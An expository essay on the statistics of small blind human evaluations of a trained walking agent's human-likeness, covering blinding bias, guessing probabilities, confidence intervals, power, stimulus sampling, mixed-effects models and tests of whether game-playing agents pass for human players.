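The best measurements of how unblinding affects judgements come from medicine, where some trials had the same outcomes judged both by assessors who knew which treatment each patient had received and by assessors who didn't. *The impact of blinding on trial results* (Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues, 2023) pooled three studies covering 83 such trials. It used odds ratios, which are the odds of an outcome with the treatment divided by the odds without it. The ratios were coded so that lower values favour the treatment, and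 those from unblinded assessors were 0.86 times those from blinded assessors (95% confidence interval 0.81 to 0.92). For example, if blinded assessors' judgements gave an odds ratio of 0.70, unblinded assessors' judgements would give about 0.60.

Comparing blinded trials with separate unblinded trials gives a similar figure, 0.82, but this evidence is weaker because the unblinded trials may be poorly run in other ways. One study adjusted for whether staff could foresee which group the next patient would join and found no clear effect (1.04, interval 0.88 to 1.22).

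The bias seems to depend on how much judgment the outcome requires. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* pools objective and subjective outcomes and reports a ratio of 1.01, which is practically no bias. For subjective yes-or-no outcomes alone, the ratio was 0.64, but this comes from a single study with a wide interval (0.43 to 0.96). Human-likeness is highly subjective, so 0.64 is probably the more relevant figure.

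If two clips were equally human-like, blind evaluators would choose each half the time. If evaluators knew which clip was the high-level one, and this distorted the odds as much as in the medical studies, they would choose it about 54% of the time using the 0.86 figure and 61% using 0.64. These percentages aren't predictions for walking robots, but they suggest that the bias could create a small apparent effect where none exists and couldn't explain a unanimous result.

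The direction of the bias is harder to predict. *Blinding in trials of interventional procedures is possible and worthwhile* describes unblinded assessors as over-rating patients who had received the treatment, as one would expect if they hope it works. But *Association Between Risk-of-Bias Assessments and Results of Randomized Trials in Cochrane Reviews* concludes that, for subjective outcomes, the direction and size of the bias are unpredictable. An evaluator who distrusts robots, for example, might well mark the high-level clip down. A researcher who forgot to blind the evaluators therefore can't correct the result by subtracting a standard amount.

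A "human" or "AI" label could have a larger effect than knowledge of a requested level. If people are asked which clip shows the human, the label gives them the answer. If they are asked how human-like a clip looks, a team can measure the label's effect by showing everyone the same clip and telling half of them that it shows a human and the other half that it shows an AI. Any difference in ratings beyond chance then comes from the label. The same design works with requested levels if the team describes one clip as "0.1" to some people and "1" to others. Because this involves deceiving people, the team should tell them the truth afterwards.

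### A protocol for a small team

Two people can run a sound evaluation of the walker, provided that one of them never sees the key before the analysis is finished.

1. Write down the claim, the exact question, the main measure, the treatment of "can't tell" answers and the rule for excluding evaluators. Send a dated copy to someone outside the project.
2. Record 25 trajectories at each requested level, from the same 25 starting positions, with the other attributes at fixed levels. Draw the starting positions to use at random, as many as the statistics require, and keep the falls.
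3. Render every clip with one script, at the same length, camera and frame rate.
4. Ask two people who won't take part later to sort the clips from their file names, lengths and opening frames alone. Fix whatever lets them succeed.
5. Have a script assign fresh codes, balance the orders and screen positions, and save the key where the person running the sessions can't open it.
6. Recruit evaluators who haven't trained the agent, labelled its data or watched it before.
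7. Give each evaluator a practice set that isn't part of the test. Then show the real sets, ask for the best and the worst, and collect a rating of each clip. Give no feedback.
8. After the last set, ask what they looked for and whether anything other than the movement gave the clips away.
9. Lock the answers, finish the analysis on the coded data, and then open the key.
10. Publish the clips, the question, the selection rule, the number of trajectories recorded and every answer, including the "can't tell" ones.

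## Could the evaluators have been guessing?

Five people judging one set of clips is a very small test, but a small test can be informative if luck rarely produces the right answer. In the classic example, a woman claimed she could taste whether the milk or the tea had gone into a cup first. In *Mathematics of a Lady Tasting Tea*, first published in 1935, the statistician Ronald Fisher (1956) proposed giving her eight cups in random order, four of each kind. She is told the split and has to sort the cups into the two groups.

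She can choose four cups one after another in 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 = 1,680 ways. Each group of four can be chosen in 24 orders, so there are 70 possible groups, and only one is right. A person who tastes no difference would succeed 1 time in 70, or 1.4% of the time. With six cups there are only 20 possible groups of three, so a guesser would succeed 5% of the time. Fisher considered six cups useless for an experimenter who wants to ignore any result that luck produces as often as 1 time in 20. Most researchers still use that 5% threshold, and call a result "significant" if luck would produce it less often than that.

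The eight-cup test is strict because the taster fails if they swap a single pair. Of the 70 possible groups, 16 contain three right cups and one wrong one. Adding the perfect group gives 17 in 70, so a guesser would do at least this well 24% of the time. Fisher counts the better results too, because a rare score is weak evidence of skill if guessers often score higher. He enlarges the test to allow for mistakes. With twelve cups, a taster who swaps one pair gets a score that only 37 in 924 guessers (4%) would match or beat.

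### What guessing would look like

Fisher used the term "null hypothesis" for the assumption that the taster can't tell the cups apart. For the walker, the null hypothesis is that every evaluator guesses independently and is equally likely to pick any clip. An experiment can disprove this hypothesis but can't prove it.

The word "independently" matters. Fisher imagines that someone has put sugar in all the milk-first cups and no others. A taster who notices only the sugar will sort the cups into the right two groups but have to guess which is which, so the chance of a perfect score is 1 in 2 instead of 1 in 70. Similarly, all five evaluators could see the clips in the same order and each pick the last one when unsure. If they are all unsure, they will name the same clip, and it will be the right one in a third of such studies.

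Giving each evaluator a separate random order solves this problem, but it doesn't help if the evaluators discuss their answers.

### Three calculations from the same answers

Yuan and colleagues report how many evaluators chose correctly, but not how likely the evaluators were to do at least as well by guessing. That probability is simple enough to calculate by hand.

All five evaluators picked the level-1 clip as the most human-like. Someone guessing would have a 1 in 3 chance of picking it, so the probability that five guessers would all pick it is (1/3)⁵ = 1/243, or about 0.004.

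Four of the five evaluators picked the level-0.1 clip as the least human-like. If all five had guessed among the three clips, the probability of exactly four picking it would be 5 × (1/3)⁴ × (2/3) = 10/243, where the factor of 5 is there because any one of them could be the exception. Adding the 1/243 probability that all five pick it gives 11/243, or about 0.045.

Ellis Page's 1963 test checks how well the evaluators' rankings match a whole order that the researcher predicted in advance. It multiplies each clip's predicted rank by the rank the evaluator gave it, and adds up the products. A perfect order scores 1×1 + 2×2 + 3×3 = 14, an order with two neighbours swapped scores 13, and an exact reversal scores 10. If the fifth evaluator swapped the lower two clips, the panel scored 4 × 14 + 13 = 69 out of a possible 70. Five guessers can produce 6⁵ = 7,776 equally likely combinations of orders.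 One of these scores 70, and ten score 69, because any of the five people can swap either pair of neighbours. The probability that guessers would score at least 69 is therefore 11/7,776, or 0.0014.

The results differ because the calculations use different parts of the answers. Page's test gives the smallest probability because it uses all three positions and counts a near miss as partly correct. If only perfect orders count, the probability of guessing at least four out of five is 26/7,776, or 0.0033.

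Multiplying 0.004 by 0.045 would be wrong because the two answers are linked. An evaluator who has already placed the top clip correctly has only two clips left, so a guess at the bottom clip has a 50% chance of being right. Five such guesses would include at least four correct ones 19% of the time. The study is therefore good evidence that the level-1 clip stood out, but weak evidence that people could tell level 0.1 from level 0.6. The p-value of 0.0014 from Page's test comes mostly from the top clip, so it is easy to misread as support for the entire scale.

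All of these probabilities are below 5%, so the choice of test doesn't change the conclusion here, but in other cases it would. Suppose a team will announce success if at least four of five evaluators get the top clip right, or if at least four get the bottom clip right. A panel of guessers has a 4.5% chance of passing each test, but an 8.5% chance of passing at least one. This is why Fisher wanted experimenters to decide how they would interpret every possible result before running the experiment.

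### What the true rate could be

Ruling out guessing doesn't show how many people can see the difference. For that we need the true rate, which is the share of all similar viewers who would pick the right clip from these three. A confidence interval gives the range of true rates that fit the result.

The usual formula for the interval fails with so few people. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) point out in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that its error bars shrink to zero when every answer is right, so five correct answers out of five would imply a true rate of exactly 100%. In their tests on simulated data with known true rates, the formula's "95%" intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, even with 100 answers.

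The exact interval, which Clopper and Pearson introduced in 1934, asks which true rates could plausibly have produced the result. If the true rate were 48%, five people would all be right 0.48⁵ = 2.5% of the time, so 48% is the lower limit for a perfect score. Here are the 95% intervals from four methods:

| Method | 5 of 5 right | 4 of 5 right |
|---|---|---|
| Usual formula | 100% to 100% | 45% to 115% |
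| Exact (Clopper-Pearson) | 48% to 100% | 28% to 99% |
| Wilson | 57% to 100% | 38% to 96% |
| Bayesian, all rates equally likely beforehand | 54% to 100% | 36% to 96% |

Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson or Bayesian interval because the exact one is usually wider than necessary. The choice hardly matters for the top clip, since all three sound methods put the true rate well above the 33% expected from guessing. It does matter for the bottom clip, where only the exact interval includes 33%.

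The exact interval and the earlier probability of 0.045 seem to disagree because they use different thresholds, and the result is borderline enough to depend on that choice. The test allows a 5% risk of mistaking lucky guessers for good judges, while the interval splits its 5% between rates that are too low and rates that are too high, leaving 2.5% for each.

Even the perfect score is compatible with a fairly weak effect. Viewers who don't see the difference still pick the right clip a third of the time by luck, so a true rate of 48% would mean that only about 22% of viewers see it. More evaluators would narrow the range considerably. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, gives an exact lower limit of 83.2% for 20 successes in 20 trials.

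### How many evaluators are enough?

Power is the probability that a study will reach significance when the effect is real. Suppose viewers correctly pick the most human-like of three clips 60% of the time. A panel of five needs at least four right answers to reach significance. The probability of that is 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ = 0.34, so about two in three such studies would miss a real effect.

Doubling the panel to ten evaluators barely helps. They would need seven right answers, because six would happen too often by luck, and the test's power would be only 38%. Raising the power above 80% takes 23 evaluators.

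Food scientists use the same number. In their triangle test, a taster gets three samples, two of them identical, and must pick the odd one out. *A methodological review in sensory analyses of chicken meat* explains that tasters must answer even if they are guessing. *Flavonoid-Rich Extracts from Lemon and Orange By-Products*, a study of cookies, used 23 trained tasters and required 12 correct answers. The researchers wanted 80% power to detect a difference that 40% of people can taste. A third of the other 60% would guess correctly, so the expected success rate is again 60%.

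Reaching significance is possible with far fewer people if they make no mistakes. The table gives the smallest panel that can get below 5% in each format, with the probability that guessers would do as well:

| Task | Chance rate | Everyone right | One person wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the more human-like of two clips | 1/2 | 5 people (0.031) | 8 people (0.035) |
| Pick the most human-like of three | 1/3 | 3 people (0.037) | 5 people (0.045) |
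| Put three clips in order | 1/6 | 2 people (0.028) | 4 people (0.016) |
| Put four clips in order | 1/24 | 1 person (0.042) | 3 people (0.005) |

These are minimums, not recommendations. If people can order three clips correctly 60% of the time, two evaluators will both be right only 36% of the time. And if a single evaluator orders four clips correctly, the result concerns only that person's ability. That suited Fisher's tea-tasting experiment, which was about one woman, but a claim about human-likeness is about viewers in general.

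Comparing two agents takes many more people than comparing one agent with chance. *Physical AI* calculates that researchers need about 356 independent trials per agent to distinguish success rates of 60% and 70% with 80% power. They often need fewer if the same evaluators judge both agents. McNemar's test, which suits that design, uses only the evaluators who were right about one agent and wrong about the other.

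Small human evaluations are common in other fields too. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) examined studies in which people rated computer-generated language. At a leading conference in 2019, the most common design had three people rate each of 100 items. Given the typical variation in ratings, that design was likely to miss any difference smaller than 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

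Asking the same five people to judge more sets helps, but five people who each judge 20 sets don't provide 100 independent answers, because each person's habits affect all 20 of their answers. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) simulated this problem with existing ratings. When the simulation accounted for each rater's behaviour across items, the best number of raters per item rose from 40 to 100 in one dataset. In another, it rose from 9 to 20 when separate groups of raters handled separate batches.

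Recruiting more people after a disappointing result also makes guessers more likely to pass. If a team tests five evaluators on the top clip and adds five more only when the first five fall short, guessers have a 5.4% chance of passing at one stage or the other. Every further look at the data raises that chance. Researchers who want to stop early can use a sequential test, which sets a stricter standard for each look in advance. *Physical AI* describes one for comparing robot policies that needs up to 32% fewer trials than alternatives with the same error rates.

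### What a "None" option does to the chance rate

The evaluators in the studies discussed so far had to choose. The AlignDiff study by Dong and colleagues let evaluators answer "None", which made 34 answers possible: 6 complete orders, 18 with one "None", 9 with two, and 1 with three. Someone who picked one of the 34 at random would be right 2.9% of the time, compared with 16.7% for a forced order.

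Real guessers don't pick evenly from a list of 34 answers. Their chance rate is one sixth of the share of forms on which they complete the order, so it can't exceed 1 in 6. If they complete the order on half of the forms and use "None" on the rest, for example, they will be right on about a twelfth of all forms. The high scores in the study, such as AlignDiff's 93% for the walker's human-likeness, are far above the 1 in 6 maximum.

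The low scores are harder to interpret. For the walker's human-likeness, evaluators sorted the sequence model's clips correctly 1.02% of the time. If each answer was either right or wrong, there were at least 98 answers, because no smaller number gives a percentage that rounds to 1.02. If 98 people had each guessed a complete order, about 16 would have been right, and the chance of at most one being right is less than one in a million.

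Guessing can't explain this score if evaluators had to answer every form, but it can if they were able to leave forms blank. Evaluators who saw no difference and completed only 6% of the forms would be right on 1% of all forms. Evaluators would also score this low if the agent consistently looked less human when asked to act more human.

The rest of the results make abstention more likely. The hopper had only two attributes, speed and jump height, and the imitation agent trained on computed labels scored 0.67% on them. It is hard to see why an agent would consistently hop more slowly when asked for more speed, but it could easily have ignored the request and produced three clips that looked the same. Dong and colleagues could settle the matter by publishing how many answers were correct, exactly reversed, in some other complete order, or incomplete. If evaluators abstained, the few complete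 answers should be spread over all six orders, whereas if the agent did the opposite of what was asked, most would be in the reversed order.

A "None" option can also hide what people know. *Re-Evaluating the Appropriateness of the "Don't Know" Response Option*, which concerns tests of knowledge about autism, warns that people who answer "don't know" often have partial knowledge. An evaluator might be sure which walker looks most human but unable to rank the other two. On Dong and colleagues' form, this person could label one clip 2 and mark the others "None". If only complete orders count, that answer scores nothing, but the same person would have had an even chance of being right if forced to rank all three.

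Forcing evaluators to choose mixes guesses with real judgements. *The Indecision Model of Psychophysical Performance in Dual-Presentation Tasks* assumes that undecided people guess when they have to choose, and that they may favour one of the two positions.

### Agreement and correctness

Researchers often report how closely evaluators agree, as well as how often they are right. Kendall's W is a common measure of agreement between rankings, and runs from 0 (no overall agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). For the walker, each evaluator's least human-like clip gets rank 1 and the most human-like gets rank 3. The ranks add up to 6 for the level-0.1 clip, 9 for the level-0.6 clip and 15 for the level-1 clip. These totals differ from their average of 10 by −4, −1 and 5, and the squared differences add up to 42. Five identical rankings would give 50, so W is 42/50, or 0.84.

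Krippendorff's alpha compares the disagreement between evaluators with the disagreement that chance would produce. It can handle missing answers, so it is useful when people can answer "can't tell". For the walker, the average squared difference between two evaluators' ranks for the same clip is 0.27, compared with 1.43 for two ranks drawn at random from all 15. Alpha is 1 − 0.27/1.43, or 0.81, just above the 0.80 that social scientists usually require. With three clips and five people, though, one more swapped pair would have lowered alpha below 0.80.

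Neither W nor alpha depends on the requested levels. If the researchers had swapped the labels of the level-0.1 and level-1 clips, W and alpha would be the same, but nobody would have picked the right top clip. Random rankings produce a W of at least 0.84 with probability 66/7,776, six times the probability from Page's test, because evaluators can agree on any of six orders, only one of which was requested.

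For some attributes, researchers can check people's answers against a measurement. Dong and colleagues found that their annotators' labels matched the simulator's for about 86% of pairs on speed and 84% on torso height. They have no such figure for human-likeness. In a blind evaluation of human-likeness, a "correct" answer matches the level the researcher requested, so an answer may be wrong because the agent didn't behave at that level.

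Evaluators can also disagree without guessing. Suppose ten people rank three clips, and five give the requested order while the other five give its exact reverse. W is 0, and Page's test finds no trend because the total score equals the average expected from guessing. But five of the ten people got the complete order right, and ten guessers would do at least that well only 1.5% of the time. The most likely explanation is that all ten saw a clear difference between the clips but disagreed about which end of the scale looked human.

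## How much can a few clips say about the agent?

Even if evaluators see a real difference between three clips, the requested level may not have caused it, because two recordings of the same walker at the same level also differ. The walker might catch its foot in one recording and walk steadily in the other, and evaluators would call the steady one more human-like.

That suggests another null hypothesis besides guessing, which is that the agent ignores the request, its three clips happen to differ, and all the evaluators see the same difference. The clips recorded at 0.1, 0.6 and 1 are then equally likely to fall in any of the six possible orders from least to most human-like. Only one order matches the request, so the probability of a match is 1/6, or about 0.17.

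This probability stays at 0.17 whether there are five evaluators or 500, even if they all agree, because they would all be judging the same clips. Yuan and colleagues' evaluators were very unlikely to be guessing, but an agent that ignored the request would still have had a one in six chance of producing clips in the order that most of them reported.

Recording more sets of clips makes a correct order by chance less likely. An agent that ignores the request will get two independent sets in the right order 1 time in 36 (0.028), and three sets 1 time in 216 (0.005).

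One correct set is still some evidence. Evaluators correctly ordered 64% of the sets from the closely related agent that Dong and colleagues tested. At that success rate, evaluators are 3.8 times as likely to order a set correctly if the agent works as they are if it ignores the request. Someone who gave the walker a 50% chance of working should raise that to about 79% after one correct set, and to 98% after three.

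An agent that gets 64% of sets right would get three out of three only 26% of the time, so a team can't count on a perfect record from it. With eight sets, the team can allow mistakes by requiring only four or more right. An agent that ignores the request would pass 3% of the time, and the 64% agent would pass 88% of the time.

These figures assume that nobody picks the sets after watching them. A researcher who records six sets from an agent that ignores the request has a 67% chance of finding at least one in the right order. The sets must also come from separate recordings, because a walker that limps through a long recording will limp in every clip cut from it.

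The 1/6 argument applies even if the request changes what the walker does, as long as "ignores the request" means that the request has no systematic effect on how human-like the walk is. The policy that TD3BC trains always takes the same action in the same state, so if all three clips began from the same starting position, they would be identical unless the request changed something. Yuan and colleagues don't report the starting positions, so we can't tell whether any differences between their clips must come from the request. Even if they must, the differences may have nothing to do with human-likeness. A new requested level slightly changes the first action, and small changes can grow until the walker trips in one clip and not in another.

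### Why extra evaluators stop helping

Ratings make it possible to calculate how much clips and evaluators each matter. Suppose $n$ evaluators each rate $m$ clips at one requested level, and the researcher averages the ratings. The variance of that average, which measures how much it would change if the researcher repeated the study, is

$$\text{Var} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{clip}}}{m} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{res}}}{mn}$$

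The clip variance, $\sigma^2_{\text{clip}}$, measures how much clips recorded at the same level differ in how human-like they look. The residual variance, $\sigma^2_{\text{res}}$, covers the remaining variation, such as that caused by one evaluator's dislike of a particular clip or a moment of inattention. Adding clips shrinks both terms, but adding evaluators shrinks only the residual term.

With both variances equal to 1, the formula gives:

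| Clips per level | Evaluators | Ratings per level | Variance of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 500 | 500 | 1.002 |
| 10 | 5 | 50 | 0.12 |

If five evaluators rate one clip, adding nine more clips reduces the variance by nine tenths, whereas adding 495 more evaluators reduces it by only a sixth and requires ten times as many ratings in total.

The two variances are probably not equal, and none of the walker studies estimates them. A rough comparison comes from a study by Johannes Hönekopp in which 31 people judged the attractiveness of 60 faces. Differences between the faces accounted for 26% of the variance, and individual tastes for particular faces together with random error accounted for 59%. If the same proportions held for clips of a walker, increasing the evaluators from five to 500 would cut the variance by 31%, while increasing the clips from one to ten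 would still cut it by 90%.

An analysis that ignores the clip variance can find an effect of the request when there is none. Suppose an agent ignores the request, and a researcher uses a t-test on the evaluators' ratings to compare one clip from a low level with one from a high level. If both variances equal 1, the difference would be significant 32% of the time with five evaluators, instead of the intended 5%. With 500 evaluators it would be significant 93% of the time, and half of those differences would be in the requested direction. A larger panel makes the error more likely because two clips almost always differ a little, and more evaluators measure that difference more precisely.

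Psychologists have known about this problem since at least 1973, when Herbert Clark named it in the title of a paper, *The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*. Researchers were testing people on a small sample of words and drawing conclusions about language in general. Their statistics allowed for the chance that other people would respond differently, but treated the words as fixed, ignoring the chance that other words would produce a different result.

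In *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, Forster and Dickinson used simulations to measure how often the two standard tests produce false positives. One test compares averages for each participant, and the other compares averages for each item. In extreme cases, these tests produced false positives at least ten times as often as they should have.

The same mistake is possible with any kind of stimulus. Wells and Windschitl (1999) recommend "stimulus sampling", using several examples of a category whenever they might differ. They describe three experiments that didn't do this and conclude that the resulting averages and error estimates have no real value. *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (Judd, Westfall and Kenny, 2012) shows how to account for the sampling of stimuli in the analysis. A factor is random when its members are a sample from a larger population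 that the researcher wants to draw conclusions about. Evaluators are almost always a random factor, and the clips are too if the conclusion is about the agent.

A later review, *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor* (Judd, Westfall and Kenny, 2017), shows that a small sample of stimuli limits statistical power. In one of its examples, two conditions differ by half a standard deviation and stimuli account for 30% of the variance. With four stimuli per condition, the review's formula gives a maximum power of about 20%, even with an unlimited number of participants. With 16 per condition, the maximum rises to about 70%. Researchers often use too few stimuli. The review cites a field in which the average study had 80 participants but only 12 targets for them to judge.

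### Evaluators and clips in one model

A mixed-effects model estimates the effect of the request while allowing for both samples. It is called "mixed" because it combines fixed effects, which are the same for everyone, with random ones, which vary from one evaluator or clip to the next. For the rating $y_{ij}$ that evaluator $i$ gives to clip $j$, a suitable model is

$$y_{ij} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x_j + a_i + b_i x_j + c_j + e_{ij}$$

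Here $x_j$ is the level requested for the clip, $\beta_0$ is the average rating at level 0, and $\beta_1$ is the average rise in the rating as the request goes from 0 to 1. The researcher mainly wants to know $\beta_1$. The other terms describe departures from the average:

- $a_i$ is the evaluator's generosity.
- $b_i$ is how much more or less strongly than average this evaluator responds to the requested level.
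- $c_j$ is the clip's luck, meaning how much more or less human-like it looks than a typical clip at its level.
- $e_{ij}$ is the residual.

Suppose $\beta_0$ is 3 and $\beta_1$ is 2, on a scale from 1 to 7. A typical clip at level 0.6 would then score 3 + 2 × 0.6 = 4.2. Suppose also that a generous evaluator adds 0.5 and responds to the level as strongly as the average person, so $b_i$ is 0. If a stumble in this clip takes off 0.8 and the residual adds 0.1, the rating is 4.0. These parts can't be separated from a single rating, but the software can use many ratings to estimate the typical size of each kind of departure, because everyone marks down an unlucky clip, whereas a strict evaluator marks down every clip.

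Statisticians call evaluators and clips "crossed" when every evaluator sees every clip. *Intuitive Logic Revisited*, a study of how people judge logical arguments, explains that researchers previously had to analyse participants and items separately because classical methods could handle only one random factor. A crossed model handles both at once. The lme4 package in R, a widely used statistics language, fits this model with the formula `rating ~ level + (level | evaluator) + (1 | clip)`. Leaving out `(1 | clip)` is the mistake Clark described.

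With one clip per level, the model can't separate the effect of the request from variation between clips. The level-1 clip may look human because the request worked or because that recording went well, and there is no other level-1 recording to compare it with. Software may still produce an estimate if the model assumes, as this one does, that ratings rise in a straight line. But fitting a line to the three clips' average ratings uses up two of the three pieces of information, and the one left is far too little for estimating how much clips vary.

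With two or three clips per level, the fitting procedure may fail to converge on an answer. It may also estimate the clip variance as exactly zero, which again assumes that luck in the choice of clips had no effect. Judd and colleagues recommend starting with every random term that can be estimated from the design and, if the model doesn't converge, dropping complicated interactions that probably don't exist. The clip term is not one of those interactions, so removing it to get rid of a convergence warning brings back the original problem.

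If each evaluator rates each clip only once, the analysis can't separate an evaluator's lasting dislike of a clip from a momentary lapse, because both end up in the residual. Showing some clips twice would separate them. Missing answers are a more serious problem, because the model's estimates are unbiased only if answers go missing at random. "Can't tell" answers don't go missing at random, because people give them mostly when the clips look alike.

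A small team can skip the model and either analyse the average rating for each clip, or compare the share of sets that come out in the requested order with the 1/6 expected by chance. Both methods account for an unrepresentative choice of clips, but not for a panel with unusual tastes.

### These clips, this agent or this training method

How much a researcher needs to sample depends on the claim. The most modest claim is that people see a difference between these three clips, and it requires sampling only the evaluators. Analyses that treat the stimuli as fixed support this kind of claim. Katie Wolsiefer explains, in work on implicit measures, that results from such analyses generalise to other participants only if those participants see exactly the same stimuli.

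Showing Yuan and colleagues' three clips to another 50 people would therefore be a poor replication. *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* recommends a new, comparable set of stimuli, and often a larger one, so that the result can't depend on quirks of the originals.

A researcher who claims that this trained agent follows requests for human-likeness has to sample clips as well as evaluators. The clips should start from the range of states the claim covers. If the walker always starts upright and still, the evaluation can't show whether it also follows the request after a push.

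Using the same starting states at every level makes the comparison more precise. Some starts produce a better walk whatever the request, and when each start appears at all levels, that advantage cancels out. If starting states caused half of the clip variance, matching them would halve the part of the error that comes from clips, without taking more of the evaluators' time. Judd and colleagues recommend that experiments in general include a random factor in every condition whenever possible.

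The broadest claim is that the training method produces agents that follow requests. Supporting it requires several training runs, because two runs of the same program with different random seeds can produce very different agents. The 1/6 argument applies here too. Suppose training gives the human-likeness setting an arbitrary meaning, so that each agent has its own fixed order of levels from least to most human-like. One agent in six would have the requested order and get it right in set after set. Evaluators would correctly conclude that this agent follows the request, but the training method would have produced it by luck. Two more training runs would probably reveal this, which even a hundred more clips of the same agent couldn't do.

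Yuan and colleagues' results on an ordinary walking task show how much training runs can differ. They trained walkers with TD3BC, using a reward learned from crowd workers' comparisons, and scored them on a scale where an expert agent gets about 100. With a simple reward network and one of the datasets, the average over three runs was 74.5, with a standard deviation of 59.1. They don't report the separate scores, but two runs near 109 and one near 6 would give those figures, which would mean two excellent walkers and one that hardly learned to walk.

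With the same algorithm, the instability depended on the type of network and the source of the comparisons. On the same data, a transformer, a more elaborate kind of network, averaged 110.75 with a standard deviation of only 0.9. The simple network did almost as well (110.4, with the same standard deviation) when the comparisons came from a script instead of crowd workers. Researchers therefore have to measure the variation for the method they use rather than assume a typical amount.

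These scores measure walking, and training may give steadier results for human-likeness. Dong and colleagues used their strength model to score how closely each agent's human-likeness matched the request, with higher scores being better. Their TD3BC-based walker scored 0.510 ± 0.006. If the ± covers separate training runs, as it usually does in this field, those runs followed the request almost equally well, as measured by the strength model.

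In describing the blind evaluation, Yuan and colleagues don't say which training run produced the three clips, or whether they all came from the same run. If one run in three fails, a study of one run has a 33% chance of including a failure, compared with 70% for three runs and 87% for five. Each new run should repeat every stage that involves chance, including training the strength model and the reward model. The researchers would also need new comparisons to claim that the method would work with other annotators.

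### How to spend 60 judgements

Suppose a team can afford 60 judgements, where one judgement means that one evaluator watches a set of three clips and rates each of them. The team wants to know how much more human-like the walker looks at level 1 than at level 0.1. For $S$ sets, $N$ evaluators and $R$ training runs, shared out evenly, the variance of the estimated difference is

$$\frac{2\sigma^2_{\text{clip}}}{S} + \frac{2\sigma^2_{\text{res}}}{60} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{taste}}}{N} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{run}}}{R}$$

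The 2s are there because each difference involves two clips. The taste variance measures how much evaluators disagree about the size of the difference between the levels, and the run variance measures how much that difference varies between trained agents. The last term matters only for a claim about the training method. With all four variances equal to 1, some possible plans are:

| Plan | Variance for the agents tested | Variance for the training method |
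|---|---|---|
| 1 set, 60 evaluators, 1 run | 2.05 | 3.05 |
| 12 sets, 5 evaluators who judge all of them, 1 run | 0.40 | 1.40 |
| 20 sets, 20 evaluators who judge 3 each, 1 run | 0.18 | 1.18 |
| 60 sets, 60 evaluators who judge 1 each, 1 run | 0.08 | 1.08 |
| 20 sets, 20 evaluators who judge 3 each, 5 runs | 0.18 | 0.38 |

Showing one set of clips to 60 people is by far the worst plan, and giving each person a different set is the best one for a claim about a single agent. Judd and colleagues likewise found that, for the same number of responses per person, a study has more power if each participant sees different stimuli. In their example, 30 people respond 15 times each, which requires 15 stimuli if they all share a list and 450 if each has a separate one. It might be impossible to find 450 suitable photographs, but a simulator can record another walk in seconds.

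With 60 different sets and one judgement per set, the researchers can't tell whether a strange answer came from a strange clip or a strange evaluator. Using 20 sets with three judgements each is slightly less precise, but it lets them estimate how much the clips and the evaluators each affect the answers. They can also order the clips in each set by average rating and count the sets that match the request. If the agent ignores the request, seven or more of the 20 sets will match only 4% of the time. Seven out of 20 would still be a poor result for a control that is supposed to work, so the researchers should report the share of correct sets as well as the p-value.

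A team that can find only five evaluators should ask each of them to judge 12 sets. At four seconds a clip, each person would watch less than two and a half minutes of footage. Disagreements in taste would then account for half of the remaining variance (0.20 of 0.40), so adding a sixth evaluator would reduce the variance more than adding a thirteenth set.

To support a claim about the training method, the team should spread the 20 sets over five training runs, with four sets from each. This lowers the variance from 1.18 to 0.38 with the same number of judgements, but it requires four more training runs and gives less certainty about any one agent. If the team can't do the extra training, it can still use all 60 judgements on the agent it has, as long as it limits its conclusion to that agent.

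## When can an agent be said to pass for a person?

Yuan and colleagues never showed their evaluators a person walking, so more footage of the walker could not establish that it passes for a person. When evaluators see an agent's clip beside a human's and can't tell them apart, they have to guess which is the human, and they will pick the agent half the time. The target for the agent is therefore 50%, not 100%.

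### Running across a game map

Devlin and colleagues tested two agents that had learned to run to a target on a large video game map. The "symbolic" agent received only a few numbers, such as the distance and direction of the target, while the "hybrid" agent also received a coarse depth image of the scene. Sixty of the researchers' fellow employees each watched ten pairs of clips and said which clip in each pair was more likely to be human. Six of the pairs showed a human player beside an agent, which was the hybrid agent for half of the evaluators and the symbolic agent for the other half.

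The judges chose the human in 84% of trials against the hybrid agent and 77% against the symbolic one, and the majority correctly identified the human in every pair. Devlin and colleagues set no formal pass mark, but neither agent would have met a reasonable one.

In the other four pairs, which showed the two agents side by side, evaluators usually found the hybrid agent more human-like. Yet it was, if anything, easier to tell apart from a person than the symbolic agent was. The 7-point gap may be due to the particular clips used, since each figure comes from only six pairs. But the rest of the session also seemed to affect people's judgements. Evaluators whose human clips appeared beside the hybrid agent preferred it to the symbolic one 78% of the time, compared with 62% for the other group.

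In *Navigates Like Me*, Milani, Juliani and colleagues (2023) tried to build an agent that would pass for a person. They started from the hybrid agent, penalised it for swinging the camera, bumping into walls and dawdling, and let it turn in smaller steps. They then recruited 50 evaluators for the hybrid agent, 50 for the symbolic one and 92 for the new one through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for paid online tasks. Everyone assigned to the same agent saw the same six pairs.

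An agent passed if the 95% confidence interval for the median of the evaluators' scores included 50%. Both older agents failed, with medians of 83% and intervals of 67% to 100% (symbolic) and 83% to 100% (hybrid). The new agent passed with a median of 50% and an interval of 50% to 50%.

The interval's zero width comes from using a median and doesn't show perfect precision. A score out of six can only move in steps of about 17 percentage points, and the typical evaluator gets three out of six for any true accuracy between about 42% and 58%. An agent that people detected 57% of the time would therefore probably pass. If the 552 answers were independent, guessing would produce a result that far from 50% in only about one in 1,000 studies, so the mean score would have been a stricter measure.

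The spread of the scores supports the researchers' conclusion. The middle half of the evaluators got between two and four pairs right, which is what guessing produces. If half of the evaluators had known how to spot the agent and the other half had read the same signs backwards, the average would still have been 50%, but the results would have clustered near the highest and lowest scores. Differences between pairs are harder to rule out. If evaluators picked the human 70% of the time in three of the pairs and 30% of the time in the other three, the middle half would still score between two and four.

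Evaluators' confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. On a five-point scale where 1 means extremely certain, their median rating was 2.17 for both the new agent, which they couldn't detect, and the symbolic agent, which they usually could. So a researcher can't replace the test by asking people whether they feel unsure.

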